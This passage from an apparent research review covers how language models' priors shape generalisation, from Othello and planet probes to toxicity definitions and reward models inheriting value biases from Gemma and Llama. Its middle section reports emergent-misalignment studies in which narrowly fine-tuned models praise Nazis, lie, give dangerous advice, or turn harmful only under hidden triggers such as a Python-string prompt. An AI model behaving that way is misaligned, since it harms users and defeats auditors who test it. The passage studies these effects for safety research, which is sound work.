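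A smaller test covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other positions were poor, though the result may not hold for newer models.

### A good predictor can use another concept

Vafa and colleagues' results on Othello suggest what a model might learn instead of the intended theory. Their transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal next moves, compared with 0.63 for boards with different ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model had apparently learned enough about the board to predict the next move, but often failed to track the rest.

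Pretraining still helped. When the researchers trained models to tell which player had more pieces, the pretrained transformer was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for one without pretraining. A low score on the probe therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned nothing about the state.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the planet model's failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, without telling the model which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. They then checked which quantities they could read from the model's internal activity.

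A model given the last 100 positions represented the shape of each orbit, the ellipse Kepler described, almost perfectly, while a model given only two positions did the same for Newton's forces. The first model relied less on Newton's concepts but predicted orbits better. Failing a test for Newton's theory therefore doesn't show that a model has no coherent theory, because it may have learned Kepler's.

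The same can happen with goals. Suppose a shopping assistant learns to predict purchases. Some customers buy decaffeinated coffee for their health, and others because they like the taste. While both groups keep buying the same coffee, the assistant can predict their purchases perfectly without distinguishing their goals. If it then has to recommend something new, it may offer a sugary coffee drink to someone trying to eat well.

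To use the probe here, an auditor would treat each customer's goal as the state and create small datasets about new questions whose answers depend on that goal, such as which gift the customer would return. Two customers with the same goal should get similar predictions even if their purchase histories differ. This is a proposal based on experiments with planets and board games. It would be harder to carry out with customers, because nobody can look up a customer's true goal the way physicists can calculate a true force. The auditor could start with simulated customers whose goals are known.

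### When a definition conflicts with the model's own concept

When a user defines a term to remove ambiguity, the definition may conflict with the concept the model learned in training. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez studied this conflict using toxic comments in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026). Their plain-language account, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example of "you are awful at this". A gaming site might consider this comment toxic because it insults another player, but it is not hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

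The researchers asked nine language models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar each explanation was to six datasets' definitions. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately. After allowing for differences between datasets, the correlation was 0.41. With four examples in the prompt, it was 0.62, so examples didn't remove the advantage of starting with a similar concept.

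Giving the models the official definition raised average accuracy by only about two percentage points. Across the improved prompts, the models corrected 35% of the errors they had made when given only the name of the task. They corrected 21% of the errors they had made with more than 90% stated confidence.

The models did respond to definitions, including wrong ones. When Casanova and colleagues substituted a definition from another dataset, the models generally labeled too few comments as toxic under narrow definitions and too many under broad ones. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so it did not reveal that the definition was wrong.

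One wrong definition slightly outperformed the right one, with 82.6% accuracy compared with 82.0%. It may have been closer to the models' own concept, or to how people had labelled the comments. Some apparent errors may also reflect ambiguous or biased labels. The study is correlational, and all nine models had received instruction training, so it can't show which stage of training produced their concepts.

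Words that describe goals can cause the same problem. A user who asks for a "quiet" flat may mean one without traffic noise, while the model interprets the word as meaning one without neighbours. An auditor can ask the model what the word means, give it the user's definition, and then test it on flats that fit only one of the two definitions. The test is necessary because the model's choices may not match the definition it gives.

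### Goals the tester did not consider

All these tests depend on the tester thinking of the rival goals. Si and colleagues chose their features by hand, and Vafa and colleagues had to specify the theory they were testing for. The CoinRun agents could have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level instead of just moving right. Langosco and colleagues could test this only because they had thought of the wall, and their further experiments favoured "move right".

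An unnoticed third feature can also explain a result. If the short morning meetings in the demonstrations also had fewer participants, the assistant may have assumed that the user dislikes crowds. Altering only one feature does not always rule out such explanations. A new name may suggest a different age or social class as well as a different gender, and a meeting moved to the afternoon may conflict with collecting a child from school.

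A preference for one feature over another holds only for the features, wording and model tested. An auditor cannot infer from GPT-3's preference for sentiment over punctuation whether it would attribute a refusal of help to pride or to a wish for privacy. Si and colleagues suggest grouping data automatically to find features that a person might miss, but somebody would still have to decide which groups correspond to goals. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly with the number of goals. Twenty goals make 190 pairs, so an auditor may have to start with those where a wrong guess would do the most harm.

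## How narrow fine-tuning reveals what a pretrained model assumes

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asked for help with a Python program and the assistant supplied insecure code without any warning. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A journal version of their work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

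The 6,000 exchanges fit both "write insecure code" and "be harmful in general", so they didn't determine which of the two the model would learn. That depended on the model's inductive bias, much of which came from earlier training.

Later experiments found that the effect is common but uneven. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it and also caused it by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training on wrong advice, and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time afterwards.

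The effect of narrow fine-tuning depends heavily on the question the model is asked. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) scored answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). After Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was trained on insecure code, its average score fell from 100 to 78 on a question about its one wish, but only from 100 to 99 on a question about gender roles.

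### The same code, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe and reuse:

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment on standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same help | Secure code | No |
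| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security | The same insecure code | No |

The educational dataset turns this experiment into a counterfactual demonstration test that uses a whole training run in place of each inference. The assistant's replies stay the same and only the user's request changes. Changing the request affects whether the model becomes malicious, so insecure code alone is not enough to make it so. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request matters because it gives the assistant a harmless reason to write insecure code.

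Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose a learner considers three descriptions of the assistant, with the made-up starting weights below. A helpful assistant writes insecure code by mistake 1% of the time and always writes it when asked to. The other two assistants always write it.

| Description of the assistant | Starting weight | After two unrequested examples | After two requested examples |
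|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| Harmful in general | 0.015 | 0.75 | 0.015 |
| Harmful only in code | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.005 |

The unrequested examples nearly rule out "helpful", but the odds between the other two descriptions stay at 3 to 1 no matter how many examples follow. The requested examples don't change any of the odds, because all three descriptions predict them equally well.

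The control adds both a user request for insecure code and a good reason for it, so it doesn't show whether the request alone would have been enough.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, kept the requests and replies but added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example. When they removed this prompt for testing, the models still wrote insecure code, but their broad misalignment was much lower than that of models trained without the prompt. A prompt saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error also worked. A similarly worded prompt that mentioned writing code but no errors did not, so the prompt's meaning mattered.

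The same prompt also worked on a harmless dataset in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these answers causes some emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes does not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nonetheless "perceives" malign intent in the odd answers, and that the prompt provides another explanation for them.

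### What the controls leave behind

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational control dataset, then wrapped each test question in text about preparing materials for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never on the plain questions. Models trained on secure code were close to zero on both. So in GPT-4.1, the teaching request in the training data had partly hidden the general misalignment instead of preventing it. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% misaligned answers.

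Dubiński and colleagues found a stronger version of this effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which count against "be harmful in general". When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string. The questions were still about wishes and boredom, not code. The model had therefore learned something narrower than "be harmful" but much broader than "write insecure code".

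In a similar experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Only the fish dishes, which made up 20% of the data, contained poison. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

These experiments measure how a model behaves after training. The idea that the model works out what its trainers wanted is an interpretation of that behaviour, and nobody has observed such a guess inside the model. Tan and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require one. If a system prompt makes the harmful replies less surprising, training has less to correct, so it changes the model's general behaviour less.

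One result is hard to explain in terms of intentions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With that prompt, the trained models nearly always gave their name as Hitler when the question also used the formatting instruction from training, but many also did so under "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A learner that understood why the trainers had included the system prompt would be unlikely to respond the same way to its opposite. The models seem to have learned, at least in part, to associate the behaviour with the prompt's wording. The results varied a lot between training runs, and a different training prompt produced a much narrower trigger.

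### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

A model can learn the narrow lesson when training penalises changes in its behaviour outside the training subject, as Anna Soligo and colleagues showed in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). They compared this narrow solution with the general one and found that the general solution was more efficient and more stable. It fit the training data better for a given size of change to the model, and it continued to fit better when that change was slightly disturbed.

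Efficiency relates to priors because a few small training steps act roughly like a prior centred on the starting parameters, as in meta-learning. On this view, the pretrained model favours general harmfulness because its parameters have to change less to produce it.

Ordinary changes to the training procedure don't seem to remove this preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice while varying how the learning rate rose and fell. They looked for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but gave better-aligned answers elsewhere. On their larger sets of test questions, such runs scored at most about 4 points out of 100 higher on alignment. They tested only one model and one dataset, so other procedures might still find the narrow solution.

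The models also learn something more specific than to be harmful in general. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate model on harmful examples from each of the 12 combinations of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring would therefore be a greater worry as a finance tutor than as a summariser of medical articles.

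The format of the examples matters too. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. An auditor who tried only one format could badly misjudge how far the effects of a set of examples would spread.

### Changing what the model saw first

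If the bias comes from pretraining, changing the pretraining data should change it. Researchers can rarely test this on large models because of the cost, so Askin and colleagues trained a small one, GPT-2, from scratch on artificial sequences.

Each task in their artificial world has two valid answers. In one task, for example, the model can name either the last step of a sequence or the first. Neither answer is better, and the researchers simply labelled one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, then trained every model to give the aligned answer everywhere. Finally, they trained it briefly on misaligned answers to one task in one domain, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers elsewhere:

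| Task used for the final training | Measure | 32.5% misaligned in pretraining | 100% misaligned in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | Misaligned answers elsewhere | About 7% | About 15% |
| Hardest | The same, relative to the trained case | 20% | 37% |

On the easiest task, the rate of misaligned answers elsewhere stayed between 15% and 18% for every pretraining mixture. If the prior simply followed the frequencies in the pretraining data, tripling the share of misaligned answers should have had an effect there too. The result for the hardest task is also less certain than it looks, because the measure appears to be the rate of misaligned answers after the final training, without subtracting the rate before it. Some of the increase could be left over from pretraining.

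Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, worked with real text and larger models. They pretrained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the text about AI. Two versions had synthetic documents added, making up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios:

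| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the fairer test, because the researchers wrote thousands of documents for each scenario in the other column. The benefit of the aligned documents lasted through further training. After both models had the same further training and were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

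Yet the aligned documents gave no protection against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four versions on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. Every version became broadly misaligned, and none consistently did better than the others.

The three descriptions of the assistant suggest a possible reason. Documents about well-behaved AI may raise the weight on "helpful", but harmful examples soon rule that description out. The result then depends on the odds between "harmful in general" and "harmful only here", which the documents may not have changed. Changing those odds might require pretraining text about AI systems whose faults are limited to one area. Tice and colleagues did not test this, and they had the resources for only one training run per version.

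### Did the models just lose their safety training?

A rival explanation of emergent misalignment is catastrophic forgetting, in which further training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Developers train chat models to be harmless at a late stage, and emergent misalignment might be the behavior that remains after fine-tuning erases that training. The model would not have to choose between a general and a narrow lesson. If so, an auditor could infer that safety training is fragile, but would learn little about how the model interprets examples.

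The control datasets are evidence against the simplest version of the forgetting explanation. Training on secure code or on the educational dataset also changes the model, but neither produces misalignment on the standard questions. Forgetting could still be the cause if harmful examples erode safety training more than harmless ones do.

Wang and colleagues tested that possibility with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their measure of misalignment because of a few narrow problems. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version, so loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. But the model had learned to be a helpful assistant, and it may have lost some of that. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, reasoning models without safety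 training became more misaligned than models that had it.

If fine-tuning only causes forgetting, the model should also drift back towards its pretrained behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned and pretrained models question by question and found that their harmlessness scores correlated at only about 0.3. On some questions, the fine-tuned model was less harmless than the pretrained one. When the question about making a quick buck was put in a code-like template, the pretrained Qwen model scored 96 and the model trained on insecure code scored 74. Forgetting alone would not make a model worse than its pretrained version. The comparison is rough, because pretrained models don't follow instructions well and needed a different prompt.

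If fine-tuning had merely uncovered the pretrained model, the version trained on text about aligned AI should have done much better than the others. Tice and colleagues found that it did not. Together, these findings suggest that forgetting is part of the explanation but not all of it.

Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. Both accounts can explain this fast recovery, since the model could have relearned its safety training or the new examples could have ruled out "harmful in general". The recovery may also be incomplete. After 10,000 harmless examples, Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers under the Python prompt, though only 0.41% of the time.

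### Forecasting where the effect will spread

An auditor would like to know how a model will generalise before anyone fine-tunes it. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training prompts in the original model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

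The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers averaged harm over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the network layer with the strongest correlation. A forecast for a single prompt would be less accurate. Distance also did not predict how answers changed when the researchers reworded a question or added a random token to its end.

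Zhang and colleagues tried to predict each question's score after fine-tuning from the activations it produced before fine-tuning. They summarised the activations with 150 numbers and fitted a regression, which explained about 20% to 50% of the variance in scores on held-out questions. The pretrained model's own answers predict the scores much less well, since a correlation of 0.3 explains only about 9% of the variance. An auditor who questioned a pretrained model and found its answers harmless would therefore have learned little about how it would behave after fine-tuning.

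Fitting the regression, however, requires fine-tuning the model and scoring its answers to some of the questions. It could still save a developer work. The developer could fine-tune a trial copy, score a few hundred answers, and use the regression to choose which of many thousands of other questions to test first. Nobody knows how well this would work for other models, because Zhang and colleagues made these predictions only for two related Qwen models and a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

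An auditor can calculate distance without a trial run, but can't use it to predict whether fine-tuning will do harm. Li, Dai and colleagues calculated it from the prompts alone, and the secure and insecure datasets contain the same prompts. The forecast would therefore be the same for both, though only the insecure dataset causes misalignment. If there were an effect, distance can help an auditor estimate where it would spread, such as to other requests for advice after training on bad medical advice.

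Even Zhang and colleagues' best regression left almost half the variance unexplained, so an auditor would still have to test the finished model. The tests should include prompts that imitate the format and wording of the training data, because Dubiński and colleagues' models passed the standard questions but failed on such prompts.

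## Reward models trained on the same preferences from different base models

Developers usually build a reward model out of an existing language model. They replace the part that predicts the next word with one that produces a single score, then train the result on people's comparisons. The reward model therefore starts with whatever the language model had learned about what people want. If two developers use the same comparisons and settings but start from different language models, any difference in what their reward models favour comes from the starting point or from chance.

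*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison, mainly between Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemma models. It is the most direct evidence so far that a prior from pretraining can survive training on human preferences.

### Scoring every possible answer

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had reward models score every token on their lists as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The list has about 128,000 tokens for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma model. The method, called exhaustive token search, finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without sampling.

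One study tested ten leading open reward models. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data, starting one from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variations of "freedom" highest.

Across all ten reward models, base model alone accounted for just over a quarter of the variation in how similarly two models ranked the tokens. Its effect was only marginally significant once the analysis included each model's position on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models. Models with the same base were often next to each other on the leaderboard, so the effects of base model and leaderboard position were hard to separate.

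### Agency and communion

In 2026, Christian and colleagues used word lists from psychology to look beyond one pair of words. The lists cover agency, or the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion, or relationships with other people, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The published dictionary contains word stems, which the researchers completed by hand because automatic completion produced mistakes such as "winter" from "win".

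They gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes in wording such as "ever", "of all time" and "in the world". For each model and question, they found the median rank of the words in each category.

When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a model that merely scored familiar words highly would do so for both questions.

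A second set of word lists, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. The difference between models reversed in the same way for words about care, which Gemma-based models ranked higher as the best thing and lower as the worst. But for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the rankings differed in the same direction on both questions, so those differences may have little to do with values.

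The differences in agency and communion had effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the ranks in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rank from the group that ranked a category higher would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

The labels are also relative, because communion words outnumbered agency words among the highest-scoring tokens whichever base model was used. On average, the top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model.

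Model size could also explain the difference. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while the six Llama-based ones had between 3 and 8 billion. The developers had also used different data and methods. Comparing the ten models was therefore not enough to show that pretraining caused the difference.

### Looking for the difference in the base models

If the reward models had inherited the difference, it should also appear in the language models they came from. Christian and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same questions and recorded the probability each gave to 82 agency and communion nouns that were single tokens in both vocabularies. Llama ranked agency words higher as the best thing, Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed for the worst thing. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

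In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), three pretrained models chose the first option for at least 94.9% of the multiple-choice questions in every set. The paper excludes these answers from its analysis because the models had not learned the answer format. Reading a pretrained model's probabilities for an open question avoids this problem.

### Treating the difference between two models as a reward

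Christian and colleagues also used a result from the mathematics of training chatbots to look for the largest differences between Gemma and Llama without choosing the words in advance.

A developer who trains a chatbot with a reward model usually wants high scores without moving too far from the original model. For a prompt x and response y, call the original model's probabilities π_base(y | x) and the reward r(x, y). The developer looks for the model π that maximises

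average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, π_base)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x) ÷ π_base(y | x)] over the responses π gives. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. A small β makes moving away from the original model costly. The best solution is

π_r(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this into the objective, which becomes [log Z(x) − KL(π, π_r)] ÷ β. Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_r.

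The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model in the place of the prior. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = (1/β) × log[π_r(y | x) ÷ π_base(y | x)] + (1/β) × log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking, and neither does the positive factor 1/β. The ranking therefore depends only on the ratio of the two models' probabilities.

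The formula works for any two models that give every response some probability, even if neither was trained from the other. Christian and colleagues calculated the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama if Gemma had been trained on it. They call this an implicit reward.

Used directly, the log ratio gives too much importance to answers that neither model would ever produce. The probabilities below are made up to show the problem:

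| Answer | Probability under Gemma | Probability under Llama | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| "Love" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A fragment of computer code | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹² | 13.8 | 0.000000000007 |

The code fragment has by far the highest log ratio, although both models would almost never give it as an answer. The weighted score in the last column solves this by multiplying the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

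score = ½ × (P_Gemma + P_Llama) × (log P_Llama − log P_Gemma)

To test the score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". They then compared the copy with the original using eight formulas to see which could recover those words. The weighted score and one other formula did best. They chose the weighted score because swapping the two models only changes its sign.

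In a comparison of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored highest among their 85,517 shared tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a pair of asterisks used for formatting. The rest of the list was less consistent. "Friend", for example, had the sixth-highest score, which puts it on Llama's side.

"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, so model size is unlikely to explain the original difference. The gap generally grew with model size, but that doesn't necessarily mean larger models have stronger values. The score also rises when models put more probability on a single answer, even if the ratio between the models' probabilities stays the same.

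### Training reward models side by side

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They used Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a larger dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and ran exhaustive token search on each copy.

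Training on the Skywork data narrowed the gap between the two models but did not close it. The gap shrank over the first four checkpoints, then stayed about the same until training ended at step 9,578. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision".

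The size of the final gap depended more on the amount of data than on which dataset it came from:

| Reward models compared | Number of comparisons | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 13,000 to 77,000 | Still open, but narrower with more data |
| Gemma and Llama | 106,000 | Mostly closed |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Still open |
| Gemma and Llama, with regularisation | More than 630,000 | Wide |

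The researchers estimate that closing the gap between Gemma and Llama takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. After the gap stopped narrowing, training mostly repeated comparisons the models had already seen, so new comparisons may help more than extra training on old ones.

Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. On the Skywork data, its gap with the others didn't narrow and may have widened. The 100,000 figure therefore describes one pair of models and isn't a general rule.

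Another team trained the models in the last row using a different method, which kept the part of the language model that predicts words and penalised training that damaged the model's ability to write. This may also have preserved the base model's preferences, but nobody has tested that directly. The models in this row appear to be the same two that produced the original contrast between "love" and "freedom", so that contrast may be sharper than an ordinary pair of reward models would show.

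The researchers trained their own models with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters fixed. This may also have preserved some of the models' bias, and retraining every parameter might have closed the gap sooner. The researchers plotted the changes during training for only one question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

### Why so many comparisons leave a gap

Even with a hundred thousand comparisons, many may fit both sets of values equally well. For example, if someone prefers a clear explanation of a spreadsheet formula to a confusing one, we can't tell from that whether they value freedom more than love.

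In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and found that the preferred and rejected responses usually took similar positions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. The responses differed mostly in style, tone or length. Training on these datasets hardly changed the positions language models took.

Bhatia and colleagues then created a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with two responses that took opposite sides. They used it to train a Llama model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the log-ratio formula in place of a separate reward model. The model's support for immigration rose by 53 percentage points when the labels favoured support, but it moved only part of the way towards opposition when the labels favoured opposition.

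The same data had almost no effect with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a separate reward model and penalises moving away from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes. The starting model can therefore limit a change in values even when the comparisons clearly favour one.

A base model's preferences can affect a chatbot through both the penalty and the reward model. Suppose a Llama model gives "freedom" twice the probability of "love", and a reward model built from Llama scores "freedom" 0.5 higher. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of "freedom" over "love" by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, which raises them from 2:1 to about 3.3:1. If the 0.5 came from pretraining rather than people's comparisons, training has counted Llama's preference twice. Christian and colleagues did not train chatbots with their reward models, so the size of this effect in practice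 is unknown.

A model's values can also change between pretraining and preference training. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, had a large and early effect on these values. One Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points after training on real chatbot conversations, but by only 1 point after training on synthetic instructions.

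Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found a larger role for pretraining when they studied 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. They trained copies of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, some on the model's own instruction data and some on the other model's. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

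The grouping was loose, however. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data 0.03. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had trained.

These results are compatible if fine-tuning mainly changes how a model behaves on the subjects its examples cover. Conversations about immigration show a model what position to take, but few instruction examples directly teach it how to respond to an irrelevant number. An auditor looking for a reward model's inherited assumptions should therefore start with questions that the preference comparisons rarely cover.

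### Honesty and kindness about a bad cake

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies how preference training changes the balance between being honest and being kind. It uses a cognitive model, a mathematical account of how people make a choice, that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech.

In a typical question, a friend has baked a cake that the speaker privately thinks deserves one star out of five. The language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The cognitive model assumes that

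P(phrase) is proportional to exp(α × (w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression))

Information measures how well the phrase conveys the speaker's real opinion, and kindness measures how good it makes the listener feel. Impression measures how clearly the phrase shows the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The speaker's choice of phrase again follows the Boltzmann rule, with α as the rationality parameter. Fitting the weights to a language model's choices is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, with the language model as the demonstrator.

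Murthy and colleagues trained eight models, one for each combination of two base models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets and two training methods. The models' weights on information, kindness and impression changed most during the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information, and HH-RLHF generally led to more on kindness, which fits the purposes of the two datasets. But Qwen had a higher weight on information and a lower weight on impression than Llama throughout training, regardless of dataset or method.

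With PPO, all four models did converge on one measure, the cognitive model's estimate of the balance the speaker wants to project. The scale runs from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative, and all four ended near 0.7. With DPO, Qwen went almost to 1 while Llama stayed more balanced. The PPO runs all used the same reward model, which was itself built on Llama 3, so their agreement may partly reflect what that model rewards.

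The starting models had already received instruction training, so the lasting differences could have come from that stage instead of pretraining. The same is true of the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained, although they also found the same pattern in versions of Gemma and Llama that had only been pretrained. Murthy and colleagues also trained on each preference dataset only once, and longer training might have narrowed the differences.

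### What one-word answers can show

People rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in a single word, and reward models usually learn from much longer responses. Some of the top answers suggest that the prompt was unlike the models' training data. After training on the Skywork data, the Qwen-based model's favourite token was "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently part of a word from software licences. The Llama-based model's top two were "groot" and "LOVE". In these models, the difference between Llama and Gemma appears in the average ranks of many words, but the contrast between "freedom" and "love" is no longer visible at the top of the list.

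Christian and colleagues cite their 2025 search for longer answers as early evidence that the one-word results generalise. That search changed tokens step by step to raise or lower the score, and it found answers similar in tone to the best single words. But the searches for two- and three-token answers used only a Gemma-based model, so they couldn't test whether the difference between Gemma- and Llama-based models persists in longer text.

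Differences in vocabulary also make the models harder to compare. A fair comparison can use only words that are single tokens in both models, which excludes many words. Some of the tokens that favoured Llama were fragments such as "Har" and "Lib", probably the beginnings of "Harmony" and "Liberty". The researchers count "Harmony" as a communion word, so a fragment can make it unclear which category an answer belongs to.

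The controlled training covered only three model families, and no direct replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest later work is *One Bias After Another* (2026), which includes three reward models trained the same way from different base models. It mainly examines biases in answers to reasoning and knowledge questions, so it doesn't test agency and communion.

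Even a reliable difference between two reward models doesn't show which one is wrong. Someone choosing a career may want an assistant that gives more weight to independence, while someone caring for a parent may want one that gives it less. An auditor needs evidence about the people a model will serve before calling that model biased in an absolute sense. The 2025 paper compared its ten models with an online ranking by about 12,500 volunteers and found only moderate agreement, but those volunteers may not represent people in general.

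An auditor who looks only for differences between models could also miss assumptions and biases they share. The two reward models that differed on love and freedom both gave terms for minority groups some of their lowest scores.

Disagreement between reward models is useful for finding questions that the preference data left open. A developer could train two or three reward models from different base models on the same comparisons, then have them score the same responses. Where the scores disagree consistently across repeated training runs, the difference probably comes from the base models, and the developer could collect new comparisons on those questions.

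## Reading assumptions about the user from a model's internals

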